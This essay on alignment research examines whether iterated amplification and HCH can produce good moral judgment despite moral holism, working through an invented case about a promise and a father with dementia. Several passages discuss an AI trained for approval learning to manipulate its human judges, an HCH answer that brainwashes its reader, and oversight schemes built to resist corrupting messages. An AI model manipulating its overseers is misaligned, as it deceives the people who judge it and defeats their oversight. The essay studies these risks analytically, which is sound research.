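# Replies to the Holism Objection Against Iterated Amplification for Ethics

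## Iterated amplification and the holism objection in ethics

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on questions that are too hard for any one person to answer or check. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the system, and composes an answer from the replies. The system then learns to give that answer directly, and the person uses the improved system to help with harder questions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea in blog posts from 2016 onwards. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described it in technical terms and tested it on small algorithmic tasks.

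Many questions that people would want such help with are partly moral. Which transit system a city should build, for example, depends on costs and passenger numbers, but also on whose convenience matters most. Moral holists think that the bearing of any one consideration depends on everything else in the case, so they have an obvious objection to a method that breaks questions into parts. If they are right, the method could produce systems that have an excellent grasp of the facts but judge poorly what to do about them.

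### The training loop

Call the person H and the model X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team that H forms with several copies of X. When the team receives a question Q, H writes a first subquestion Q1 and a copy of X returns an answer A1. H reads it and writes Q2. After k rounds, with k fixed in advance, H writes the final answer A. What remains is a record:

(Q, Q1, A1, …, Qk, Ak, A)

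An independent copy of X answers each subquestion without seeing the other subquestions or their answers. H sees all of them and can choose Q2 based on A1.

Four processes then run side by side:

1. H and the copies of X produce records like the one above.
2. A second model, H′, trains on these records to predict what H does: which subquestion H asks next, and what final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and works with copies of X on many more questions than H has time for. Only the question and the final answer, (Q, A), go into storage.
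4. X trains on those pairs, learning to produce A from Q in one go.

In amplification, H answers questions with the help of copies of X. In distillation, X is trained to give the team's answers directly. As X improves, so does the team, which in turn gives X better answers to learn from. At the start X answers at random, so H has no useful help. X first learns the answers that H can give unaided, then the answers that H can give with the help of those simple ones, and so on.

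*My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) explains that amplification raises a helper's ability by some amount a, distillation loses some amount d, and a round is worth running only if a is greater than d. Christiano and colleagues require only that amplification make ten copies working together slightly better than one copy alone, however wasteful the arrangement, because X can learn from even a slightly better answer.

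Unlike a chess or Go program, which can train on wins and losses determined by the rules, amplification has no outside score. The standard for a good answer lies entirely in how H splits questions and combines the replies, and this is how H's values get into X. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this. In their example of comparing two transit designs, helpers estimate usefulness, cost and risk, and H then has to decide how to compare benefits and which risks are acceptable. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn these value judgments along with everything else, and will eventually help with the combining too.

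Their experiments involved nothing so contentious. A hard-coded program stood in for H on five puzzles about abstract structures. One of them concerns a permutation σ, a rule that shuffles up to 64 items, and asks where item x ends up after many applications of the rule. The program halves the problem:

σ^2k(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

To find where x lands after 2k shuffles, the program asks where x lands after k shuffles, then where that item lands after k more. The model X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation. The program had to supply only thousands or tens of thousands of decomposition steps per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues add that these results provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The permutation puzzle is also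 easy to split up because where x lands after k shuffles doesn't depend on the larger question, so a helper can answer without knowing the rest of the problem. Holists deny that moral questions have parts like that.

The research non-profit Ought focused on the more general hypothesis behind iterated amplification, known as factored cognition. It holds that sophisticated reasoning can be done through many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from what one person can do in 15 minutes at a computer, then gives that person 100 fast assistants, all copies of the same person, who also have 15 minutes each. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, the total comes to 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of thinking, with nobody thinking for more than 15 minutes. Ought left open how far this approach extends and which tasks it can't handle.

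### HCH, the ideal behind the loop

If training goes well, X ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of H would say. Christiano had already given that ideal a name in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), which he first posted in January 2016. HCH is a recursive acronym: "Humans Consulting HCH". Imagine a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if Hugh had the machine to consult. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without limit. The result looks like a tree, with the original question at the top and a short-lived copy of Hugh, a node, at every branching point. In the basic version, weak HCH, nodes can only ask and answer questions. (Strong HCH also lets them exchange messages and share stored material.)

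Christiano wrote that HCH had many problems but was, for the time being, his best way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", and that he knew of nothing better. In the comments under his post, one reader asked how the recursion ever ends. If every copy of the human passes on each question it gets, the chain is infinite and no copy does any work. Another reader suggested that each copy answer what it can and pass on only smaller pieces. A third pointed out that the definition may have several solutions, some of them sinister. For example, an answer that brainwashed its reader into repeating it would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique unless the chains of questions end, and that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions.

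In the post itself, Christiano also admitted that the more guarded Hugh is, the more likely the system is to reflect Hugh's interests, but the less it can do. He did not know whether a prudent person could have a system that was both capable and likely to reflect their interests. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, published *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano replied that the difficulties were all legitimate.

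The phrase "enlightened judgment" describes HCH accurately only if the tree reaches moral verdicts that Hugh would accept on full reflection. A holist doubts that a tree of thinkers who each work separately and briefly could reach such verdicts.

### The objection, premise by premise

As an argument with numbered premises, the objection runs like this:

1. Amplification has separate helpers judge separate parts of a question.
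2. In ethics, how much a consideration counts, and even whether it counts for or against, depends on the other considerations in the case.
3. So the subanswers, which the helpers reach separately, lose or distort what matters.
4. Putting the subanswers back together takes the very judgment of the whole case that the scheme had divided up.

The holist concludes that the team answers moral questions no better than H would alone, and perhaps worse, and that X then learns the team's mistakes.

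Premise 1 is close to how the scheme's own supporters describe it. Ought speaks of "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who lack the big picture. But the premise needs qualifying, because in the 2018 experiments X received the full set of facts with every subquestion, while the program in H's role never did. So "separate" can describe more than one arrangement, and which agent lacks which information depends on the design.

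Premise 2 comes mainly from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who calls it the holism of reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or count against it. Having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but it may not be one if someone forced you to promise or if the promised act is immoral. Dancy calls the absence of force an enabling condition, which must hold for the promise to be a reason but is not itself a reason to keep it.

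G. E. Moore made a different point, about value, in 1903. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, he argued that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains this with a formula. If two things have the values a and b, the whole they form has the value a + b + c, where c belongs to the combination and to neither part. Moore thought that a vicious person's vice and suffering are each bad, but that the two together, as deserved punishment, can be better than the vice alone.

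People often conflate these two views, but they raise different problems for amplification. Moore held that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it. On his view, a helper who looks at one part in isolation can get its value right, and the team is missing only c. Finding c requires looking at the parts together, which supports premise 4. On Dancy's view, the subanswers themselves can be wrong. A helper who reports that the promise counts heavily may be wrong about this promise, and adding up the subanswers carefully won't fix the error. The strong form of premise 3 therefore depends on Dancy's view.

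Roger Crisp argues against Dancy's holism that an action's being generous, honest or just always counts in its favour, so these core reasons stay fixed and only others vary. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate without that being any reason to do it. According to Henry Richardson's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers accept that reasons vary with context but argue that general principles explain how they vary. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle.

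The objection still stands if Dancy is wrong. W. D. Ross, whom Dancy treats as the model generalist, held that a promise always counts for something. But he also held that no general rule determines how stringent one duty is relative to another in a given case, and he left that to the practical judgment of people with a good moral upbringing. This is enough for premise 4. A team of Rossian helpers could correctly report a duty to keep the promise and a duty to prevent harm, but H would still have to do the hard part of weighing them. Richardson also cites Shelly Kagan's "additive fallacy", the mistake of assuming that a factor which makes a certain difference in one pair of cases makes the same difference everywhere. A helper who answers from general experience of promises risks making this mistake.

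Letting X reason holistically does not answer the objection, because X is trained to predict the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues stress that X need not reason as the team did. Training discards the subquestions, so X may learn to handle a problem as a whole, which they count as an advantage because solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient. But if the team's moral verdicts go wrong because the team split the question, a model that predicts those verdicts in a single step will make the same mistakes. A reply to the objection therefore has to address the answers X learns from.

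### An invented case: the promise and the gas

Here is an invented case for testing the argument. A daughter promised her father that he would never go into a care home. He now has dementia, and he leaves the gas on. Should she move him into a home?

Suppose the question goes to an amplified team, with a sensible adviser in the role of H. The adviser splits the question in the obvious way and sends each subquestion to a helper who sees nothing else.

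| Subquestion | The helper's answer | What the helper did not know |
|---|---|---|
| How binding is a daughter's promise to her father that he will never go into a care home? | Very binding. It concerns the rest of his life, and he relies on it. | Why he asked for it, and whether either of them had dementia in mind |
| How great is the danger when a man with dementia leaves the gas on? | Very great. He could kill himself and his neighbours. | What risks he had said he would rather run |
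| What does it cost a daughter to look after such a father at home? | A great deal. He needs someone there day and night. | What keeping her word means to her |

Each answer is reasonable given what the helper read. The adviser now has three results, "very binding", "very great" and "a great deal", but no common scale for comparing them. Two favour the home and one counts against it, so the adviser recommends the home.

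A holist will say that the team has overlooked why the father asked for the promise, and that his reason decides the case. Perhaps he had watched his brother lie neglected in a bad home. Then he wanted a guarantee against neglect, and a good home ten minutes from his daughter might honour the promise better than an exhausted daughter could. Or perhaps he had told her that he would rather die early in his own kitchen than live for years in an institution. In that case he accepted the danger to himself while he could still think clearly, so it is a much weaker reason to move him, though the danger to the neighbours counts as much as before. His reason for asking therefore affects both what the promise requires and how far the gas counts against keeping him at home. These are two of the three subquestions, and the helper with the gas question never heard his reason.

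A fair reply is that this was a poor split. The adviser could have asked, as a fourth subquestion, why the father wanted the promise, since H asks in sequence and can follow up. The holist has two answers. First, the adviser would have to pass the father's motive on to the other helpers, or they would still answer without knowing it. Second, to know that the motive was worth asking about and the father's taste in furniture was not, the adviser must already have assessed the whole case. On this view, premise 4 applies to splitting the question as well as to combining the subanswers.

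The second answer is harder to assess. Understanding a case well enough to ask good questions about it may be much easier than judging it correctly. People regularly ask good questions when they take a problem to a friend or a lawyer. Amplification has room to help if judging is much harder than asking, but very little if moral judgment consists mostly of asking the right questions.

### Which premise each reply attacks

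The replies open to a defender of amplification go for different parts of the argument.

- Taking the subanswers as advice is a reply to premise 4: the adviser keeps the whole case in view throughout, so nobody ever divided up the final judgment.
- Asking helpers how to approach the question counters premise 1, because a subquestion about method is not a part of the verdict.
- If every helper can read the whole case, premise 3 no longer follows from premises 1 and 2, since helpers can work separately without working blind.
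- The argument that a tree can match one long reflection also targets premise 1, on the ground that the tree can divide up the thinking time, with each node handing its notes to the next, and leave the case in one piece.
- Some defenders doubt the single act of whole-case judgment that premise 4 takes for granted, and hold that people already reach moral verdicts through many small steps.
- The last reply leaves all four premises standing and denies that they matter much, because an assistant that tries to help people does not have to settle their moral questions for them.

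## Subanswers as advice to a judge who sees the whole case

The fourth premise of the holism objection is that combining the subanswers requires the same judgment that the scheme had divided up. Defenders can accept this premise and deny that it hurts their position, because H judges the whole case at the end, having read the question, chosen the subquestions and read the replies. On this view, subanswers are advice, and H can give each one as much weight as it deserves in the case at hand, or none.

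Written out, the reply has four premises:

1. One person answers the original question, after reading all the subanswers.
2. No rule fixes how that person combines them.
3. A sensible person who has relevant advice, and is free to ignore it, usually judges a case at least slightly better than the same person without it.
4. Training needs only that slight improvement.

The defender concludes that amplification can improve moral judgment even if reasons behave exactly as Dancy describes. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Dancy's holism concerns how reasons combine, and it doesn't settle whether a person judging a case benefits from advice. In the care-home case, an adviser who knows that the father only feared neglect can discount a helper's verdict of "very binding".

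Premise 4 requires only that the subanswers help "at all", the standard Christiano and colleagues set. Their example is a team that does 10% better than a single copy of X.

### The transit example

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with their transit example in an appendix. They first consider two simpler ways to train a system to compare the designs. It could imitate human judgments, but those may be far from optimal. It could also learn from how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years. So they split the question into usefulness, cost and risks, and then split those into smaller questions. Under usefulness, some helpers identify which groups of riders a design would serve well or badly and what matters most to each group, while others forecast ridership. Under cost, helpers estimate construction costs from comparable projects, as well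 as the disruption, the effect on the landscape and the social consequences.

Christiano and colleagues leave the value judgments at the top to H, without a formula, but their breakdown also contains less obvious value judgments lower down. One subquestion under cost is how to trade off immediate costs against distant ones, which includes the task "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences". People have long disagreed about how much less a burden matters morally because it falls on people decades from now. Here that question goes to a helper three levels below the main question, along with the task of estimating interest rates. The total cost that H reads therefore already includes someone else's answer, which H can find out only by thinking to ask. So the claim that one person makes the moral judgment is only partly true of the scheme's own worked example.

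Subquestions can also cover how the parts of a case interact. In an example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the same work, the task is to defend a computer network. One helper considers attacks on the servers, another considers attacks on the routers, and a further subquestion is how the two kinds of attack might interact. In the care-home case, an adviser could similarly ask whether the father's attitude to danger changes what the promise requires. Such a question is also the natural way to look for Moore's c, the value that belongs to a combination and to none of its parts. Looking for interactions gets harder as cases grow. Ten considerations form 45 pairs and more than a thousand groups of two or more, so H needs some sense of the whole case to know which interactions are worth asking about.

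### How much help is enough

The 10% condition compares X with a team that includes H. Until X answers as well as H does alone, H's presence is enough to make the team better than X, however useful the subanswers are. Holism only becomes a problem once X matches H, because the improvement then has to come from the subanswers.

A toy calculation shows what happens next. Suppose X has just caught up, and call its quality 1. In each round, amplification multiplies the quality by 1 + g and distillation then multiplies it by 1 − l, so after n rounds it stands at

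((1 + g)(1 − l))^n

All the rates below are made up.

| Gain from amplification (g) | Loss in distillation (l) | Factor per round | Quality after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.10 | 2.59 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.045 | 1.55 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 3% | 5% | 0.979 | 0.80 |

The first row is unattainable in practice. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the team because it learned by imitating the team. If each round gains 10%, the process breaks even when distillation loses about 9%. So for a single round, it is enough that the subanswers help at all, but over many rounds they have to help by more than distillation loses.

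The second and fourth rows together show how holism could do damage without making decomposition useless. Suppose splitting questions helps a lot with factual matters but only a little with moral ones. After ten rounds, the same training would have improved the system's factual answers by half and worsened its moral answers by a fifth.

However, the formula leaves out H's freedom to ignore advice. If the helpers' moral advice becomes worse than H's own view and H notices, H can disregard it, and the team's answers stay at H's level. Quality in the fourth row would then settle at about 0.95 instead of falling to 0.80. This result is reassuring for a defender, since the worst case is a system that judges moral questions nearly as well as H does. But the result depends on H being able to tell good moral advice from bad.

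### What "better" means without an outside measure

The calculation also assumes that quality can be expressed as a number. One could find that number for a ridership forecast by waiting to see the actual ridership, but no later outcome would supply one for a moral verdict.

Yudkowsky made a version of this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, using the board game Go. Imagine a neural network that finds somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 steps, starts the first network from there, and repeats. If the original network can't improve indefinitely, neither can the result. Training relies on the network's own evaluations and never on who wins a game, so nothing reveals that play has stopped improving. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better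 than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, but he did not consider this a strong objection because he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers.

That expectation is harder to defend for ethics than for most subjects, but H can still compare two verdicts on the whole case and say what one of them missed. Suppose the adviser first recommends the care home and then learns that the father had said he would rather die early in his own kitchen. The adviser will regard the revised verdict as an improvement and can name the oversight. A holist should accept this test because it compares whole verdicts and doesn't assign a weight to any single consideration. It ranks the verdicts without giving them percentages, which is enough for training.

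Its weakness is that H might prefer the later verdict because a helper was persuasive. Closeness to what H would conclude after very long reflection would be a better standard, but nobody can observe it. There is also no reason to expect moral gains to multiply as they do in the table. An adviser who has overlooked the father's reason needs to correct that oversight only once, and over ten rounds of such corrections the gains may get smaller and smaller.

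### The stricter demand in debate theory

Research on AI debate asks more of a decomposition. In a debate, two AI systems argue about whether a claim is true, and a person judges some small part of the argument. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, analyse debates in which one system, Alice, splits a claim x into subclaims y1, …, yq and gives an answer z1, …, zq to each. A procedure that they call a one-step aggregator, M, then turns these into an answer to the original claim. It has to satisfy this condition:

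if every zi is the correct answer to yi, then M(x, y, z) is the correct answer to x

People must also be able to easily check that this holds for the split. M can reject splits that are hard to check, and both sides accept M before the debate starts.

In one of their examples, a claim counts as true if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counted in favour. The other system, Bob, can therefore pick one of the papers she counted in favour at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing her. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single error could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under Li and colleagues' proposed rules, Alice loses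 if her argument depends too heavily on single subclaims.

Holism threatens this standard. Even if helpers correctly establish how binding promises of this kind usually are, how dangerous the gas is and how much of a burden home care is for the daughter, no simple procedure that everyone accepted beforehand turns those answers into the right verdict. M receives the original claim along with the subanswers, so it could in principle treat each case differently. But then M would have to contain the moral judgment itself, and people could no longer check it easily.

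The rule about sensitivity causes a second problem. An argument for keeping the promise might need all of ten conditions to hold, such as that the father asked freely, that he understood what he was asking, and that he had dementia in mind. Like Dancy's enabling conditions, any one of these can overturn the verdict if it fails. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 when Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her, and n for an argument that needs all n of its subclaims. If an argument has d levels, one run of the debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least ρ^−d. With three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64 when ρ is 4, and 1 in 1,000 for an argument with ten necessary conditions at each level. If the rules set the limit on ρ below ten, Alice loses with such an argument even when she is right.

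The "help at all" standard survives both problems because H follows no fixed procedure and a wrong subanswer need not decide the verdict. To threaten it, a holist would have to show that subanswers leave a judge who sees the whole case no better off on average. That claim is about how people respond to advice, and it doesn't follow from any view about how reasons combine. But the looser standard gives weaker guarantees. Li and colleagues can prove that enough runs of their protocol will almost certainly expose a false claim, while defenders of amplification can only expect H's verdicts to improve.

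### Distillation as a way back to holistic judgment

The second half of the reply concerns the trained model, X. Because training discards the subquestions, X may come to treat a moral question as a whole, which Christiano and colleagues concede can be more efficient than decomposing it.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarising Christiano's scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves through a slow search of possible continuations. Its neural network then learns to predict the search's choice directly, and the improved network guides the next search. Similarly, X might learn to see at once that a promise made out of fear of neglect doesn't rule out a good home, even though the team needed several subquestions to find that out.

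This improves the helpers, though it can't correct a wrong verdict. In later rounds, each copy of X can give in one step the kind of judgment that earlier took a whole team, so H is no longer consulting narrow specialists. The comparison with Go is imperfect, because a bad habit would eventually make AlphaGo Zero lose games, while a bad moral habit in X goes uncorrected unless H notices it.

The same post lists, among the conditions the scheme needs, that distillation must not lose "important aspects of what H values". A holist has reason to worry about this. A model trained on thousands of cases in which danger outweighed a promise can score well by learning that danger outweighs promises. It would then go wrong in the unusual case where the father knew the danger and accepted it. If distillation loses 5% of quality on average, the loss may well fall mostly on such cases, which holists care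 about most.

### Whether advice can make the judge worse

H's freedom to ignore a subanswer is useful only if H uses it. People who hear a figure or a verdict first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An adviser who reads "very great" from the helper with the gas question may still treat the danger as very great after learning that the father had accepted it. The list of subquestions can also mislead, since an adviser who sees that two of three answers favour the care home may be tempted to decide by counting them.

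Defenders have a partial answer. The copies of X can work one after another, so H can question a doubtful subanswer before moving on. Christiano and colleagues also expect copies of X to be easier to coordinate than human staff, because each is trained only to solve the problem it receives and has no career or office politics to consider. If they are right, H need not worry about self-interested advisers, but would still have to worry about honest ones who know too little about the case.

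It also depends on how X is trained. In the 2018 experiments X learned to predict the team's answers, so it gained nothing by being persuasive. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use the team's judgments to build a reward function, a formula that scores X's answers, and train X to score highly. X would then gain by persuading people. Yudkowsky expects a system much cleverer than its judges to learn to manipulate them if it is trained to win their approval. Christiano agreed that amplification works only if the team can become more capable without that sort of optimisation. He thought their underlying disagreement was about how far people can decompose cognitive work, and hoped to resolve it by testing simple, concrete tasks.

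### The step that nobody divides

However large the tree, one person takes its last step. *Intuition*, a post from a series on factored cognition, points out that HCH can't decompose the step of solving a problem once the subanswers are in hand. People see the results of such steps but not how their brains produce them. The post calls these steps cognitive primitives and argues that people mostly acquire them through long experience, which takes far more time than a node has. An expert in the role of H brings good primitives along, but the tree can't add many more. For ethics, this means that excellent helpers can make a callous H better informed, but H's judgment will still be callous.

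Defenders can concede this and recommend choosing H carefully. They can add that many bad moral verdicts result from missing information, which subanswers supply. In the care-home case the adviser's judgment was sound, but nobody had told the adviser about the father's reason. The last step can also improve. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a final copy of X could answer the question in light of the subanswers, and that copy will have absorbed conclusions that H once needed help to reach. It still learns how to weigh considerations from H, however, so a defect in H's values would persist through every round.

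H may not always see the whole case. The care-home story fits on a page, but Christiano and colleagues also want to use the method on material too large for a person to take in, such as a hundred-page design document, where H would look only at small parts as needed. H would then know the case mainly through the subanswers, and premise 1 of the reply would no longer give the defender a judge of the whole. A final copy of X could fill that role, since X had the full set of facts in the experiments, but then X would be judging the whole case instead of H, whose judgment the holist was prepared to trust.

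### Whether the split defines the wrong task

Christiano and colleagues write that where no outside measure of quality exists, "we can use this kind of decomposition to define the task". A holist can reply that the decomposition defines the wrong task. Splitting the daughter's question into a promise, a danger and a cost turns it into a trade-off between three quantities. Her real question may be what keeping faith with her father means now that he is ill, which weighing those three quantities won't answer.

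Defenders can reply that amplification is defined by H's final verdict as well as by the split into subquestions, and H may decide that the subquestions missed the point. Defenders can also ask what the holist would use instead of amplification. Nobody can train a model on moral outcomes by waiting ten years to see who was right. That leaves imitating a good judge of whole cases directly, which a holist may well prefer. But then the model learns only what that judge can see without help, and the adviser in the care-home case, working alone, might never have asked why the father wanted the promise.

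Much therefore depends on whether H can recognise a bad split while working inside it. H need not do this alone, because Christiano and colleagues expect that H could delegate even the choice of subquestions once X is sophisticated enough.

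## Asking how to approach a moral question before answering it

If H delegates the choice of subquestions, the first question a helper receives is about how to approach the problem, such as "What should I find out before I advise this daughter?" The answer only tells H what to do next. It doesn't support either side of the case, so H cannot count it toward a verdict.

Questions about how to approach a moral question are meta-level subquestions, and defenders can use them against premise 1 of the holism objection, which says that helpers judge separate parts of the case. A helper can advise H on what kind of problem this is, which considerations might matter, which past cases resemble it, whether weighing considerations is the right model at all, and how to combine the replies. None of this advice is part of the verdict. The holist argued that splitting up a case and putting it back together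 both require judging the whole, and meta-level subquestions help H with those two steps. The reply depends on the empirical claim that a helper who would get the verdict wrong can still give useful advice on how to reach it.

### Angles of attack

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano accepted as a reasonable summary of his views, gives a mathematical example of asking how to approach a problem before answering it. Zhu splits progress on a hard problem, which can seem indivisible, into thinking of possible angles of attack and then trying each one. Thinking of angles splits further into looking at the problem's features and asking whether you have solved anything similar. People often reason about ethics similarly, starting from a case they feel sure about and asking how the new one differs.

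One of the five puzzles from Christiano and colleagues also involves choosing how to approach a problem, on a small scale. The program in H's role has to find the distance from x to y in a network of 64 points. It asks which point comes first on the way, then how far y is from that point, and adds one. To find the first point, the program gets one candidate from a copy of the model and another either from a second copy or by picking a neighbour of x at random. It then asks how far y is from each candidate and keeps the closer one. Because the program can always compare two candidates, the model can start with random guesses and learn which way to go.

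Translation offers a closer precedent for the moral case. In the comments on Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a critique of Christiano's scheme, Dai and Christiano discussed how a tree could translate a sentence if no node reads all of it. Christiano suggested that a node should ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, as well as how its meaning relates to the meanings of its words. An idiom's meaning can't be worked out from its words, so the first question tests whether translating the phrase part by part is appropriate. Asking whether a promise needs weighing or interpreting similarly tests whether a moral question can be handled part by part.

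X also needs practice at questions about method. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions must cover every subquestion that comes up, and they make the designer responsible for this. So a designer who trains X only on requests for verdicts can't expect it to give good advice on method.

### A short tree for the care-home case

Suppose the adviser sends each helper a twenty-word summary: "She promised her father never a care home. He has dementia and leaves the gas on. Should she move him?" The helpers don't know why he wanted the promise. The adviser adds one question for each helper.

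- *Is this a promise to be weighed, or a promise to be interpreted?* Interpret it first. He may have asked for it long before he fell ill, and "never a care home" could have meant several things.
- *What would settle what it means?* What he said when he asked, and what he was afraid of.
- *Which clear cases does this resemble?* A patient who refuses an operation in advance, knowing that he may die without it. Doctors respect that because the risk is his to take. They would hesitate if his illness were infectious.
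- *What does that resemblance suggest asking here?* Whether the father knew the danger and accepted it, and who else the gas puts at risk.

The adviser asks the daughter what her father said and learns that he would rather die early in his own kitchen. That remark settles both what the promise means and whether he accepted the danger. The separate helpers in the naive split could not see this connection. Here, questions that start from the promise and questions that start from the patient lead to the same fact, which reveals the interaction.

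The adviser can then ask how to combine these answers. A sensible helper would say that counting them won't help, and that the adviser should ask whether protecting the neighbours requires moving him. An electric cooker that switches itself off might be enough.

Anyone who already knows the solution can write a tree that finds it, so the example shows only that meta-level questions can reveal an interaction of this kind, not how often real helpers would find one.

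Helpers can also attach conditions to their replies. In the discussion under Dai's post, Christiano sketched a format for describing what someone values, which says that the person mostly cares about one thing in situations of a certain kind, but that this might change if you could influence certain other things. A helper's reply of "binding, unless he only feared neglect" can be true even if Dancy is right about reasons, while a flat "very binding" might be false. But a helper can list only the conditions that come to mind.

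### Meta-execution

In that tree the adviser decided when to ask about method. Christiano also proposed a design called meta-execution, in which every move by every worker becomes a question for a further tree. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how it works, and the care-home case would go like this:

1. In ordinary amplification, a worker reads the daughter's question and picks an action, such as asking about the promise.
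2. In meta-execution, the system puts a different question to the tree: what should a worker do next, given the material at reference #1? The reference stands for the daughter's question and all the notes so far.
3. A node reads only that sentence. It can open part of #1, or pass #1 on unread with a narrower question, such as whether the material describes a promise.
4. From the replies, the node composes an action, for example "ask why the father wanted the promise".
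5. The system carries out the action, adds the result to the notes and asks again what a worker should do next. It stops when the recommended action is to give a final answer.

People still do all the thinking, but each of them now chooses moves and works on the daughter's question only indirectly. A tree of people deliberates about a choice that one person used to make in a moment.

Christiano did not design the step of asking how to approach a question for ethics. Liam Donovan, in a comment on the proposal, suggested that starting the tree from "what should the agent do next" mainly adds security, while the rest of the proposal adds ability. Ought gives a similar reason: if reading something whole would make a person malfunction, as a manipulative argument might, nodes can examine it piece by piece instead. This protection creates a problem for a defender who has answered the holist by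 pointing to a judge who sees the whole case, because full meta-execution may have no such judge.

Yudkowsky pressed this point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. Christiano had described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody holding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols, so that the room as a whole answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky argued that people's good values affect only what they understand. If the room orders a meal, the person inside does not choose the dish. Christiano replied, much as he did about manipulation, that his aim was to combine agents without adding harmful optimisation. This answers the fear that the tree will turn against its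 users, but a tree with no harmful aims could still be morally obtuse.

One feature of meta-execution should appeal to a holist. Ought notes that if a node chooses its action without opening a reference, the system can reuse that choice in every case that differs only in the reference's contents. Reusing "the danger outweighs the promise" would clearly commit Kagan's additive fallacy, but reusing "ask why the promise was made" is nearly harmless, because if the reason turns out not to matter, the system has only asked one unnecessary question. Dancy denies that reasons behave uniformly across cases, which is compatible with having general rules about what to ask.

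### The regress

If asking good questions requires a sense of the whole case, as the holist argues, then both the adviser and the helpers need that sense. When a helper also splits its question, the next helper needs it too, and so on down the tree.

Dai gives this worry a psychological basis. To break up a request sensibly, people rely on knowledge they can't inspect, much as translators rely on their knowledge of a language, and they can fully apply it only when they see the whole request. A scheme that also divides up the work of breaking down the request therefore cuts its workers off from the knowledge they need. They may not notice, just as people with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous. A worker who sees only the words "promise", "danger" and "cost" can't tell that "never a care home" could mean two things. Christiano concedes part of this in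 a passage that Dai quotes, where he proposes to go on breaking tasks down anyway and accepts that the system will lose certain abilities.

The most direct reply is that the regress ends in quick judgments of the whole case. At some level a person reads a short account of the case and sees that the promise needs interpreting. This judgment is holistic, but much smaller than the verdict. Christiano and colleagues call decomposing a task "strictly easier" than solving it without help. Logic supports only the weaker claim that decomposing can't be harder, since anyone who can solve a task can skip the subquestions and answer it.

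A better argument for the defender is that asking an unnecessary question does less harm than missing an important one. An unnecessary question wastes one call to a helper, while missing an important one may make the verdict wrong. So a node that is unsure whether something matters should ask about it. Its first impression of the case then doesn't have to be correct, only good enough to produce a list that includes the right question.

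All this assumes a perceptive person who reads ordinary prose. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders 2018) calls such a person a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between 15 minutes and a day and mainly needs to be trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a fixed, finite set. The set has to be small enough for people to check beforehand that no message would corrupt a reader. Saunders reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. Those sizes correspond to about 10 and 38 words of English. The adviser's twenty-word summary falls between them, and the father's history would not fit.

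Saunders concludes that Christiano's approach depends on low-bandwidth oversight. If so, people would have to work out how to split up questions, including philosophical ones, before running the system.

In that version, judgments about the whole are made in advance. In the comments on Dai's post, Saunders suggested that researchers could spend as long as they liked writing an overseer's manual on how splitting a question goes wrong, then use it to train the people at the nodes. Those people would only need to follow instructions carefully, while whoever wrote the manual would need the moral perceptiveness. Dai could not see how such training would differ from giving people a program to execute.

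Another participant described an awkward friend who reads clever replies off slips of paper on dates. It is easy to get him to stop, but hard to explain what was wrong with the slips in a way that prevents similar blunders. A manual can include "ask why the promise was made", but the next case may depend on something its writers never thought of.

### Trying several framings

Perceptive people also miss framings. In the same discussion, Dai gave Christiano a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's tree split the sentence in two at every point, listed plausible meanings for each half and ranked the combinations. It found one reading, but Christiano admitted that finding the other would take a much deeper tree that searched a large database of usage or nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused.

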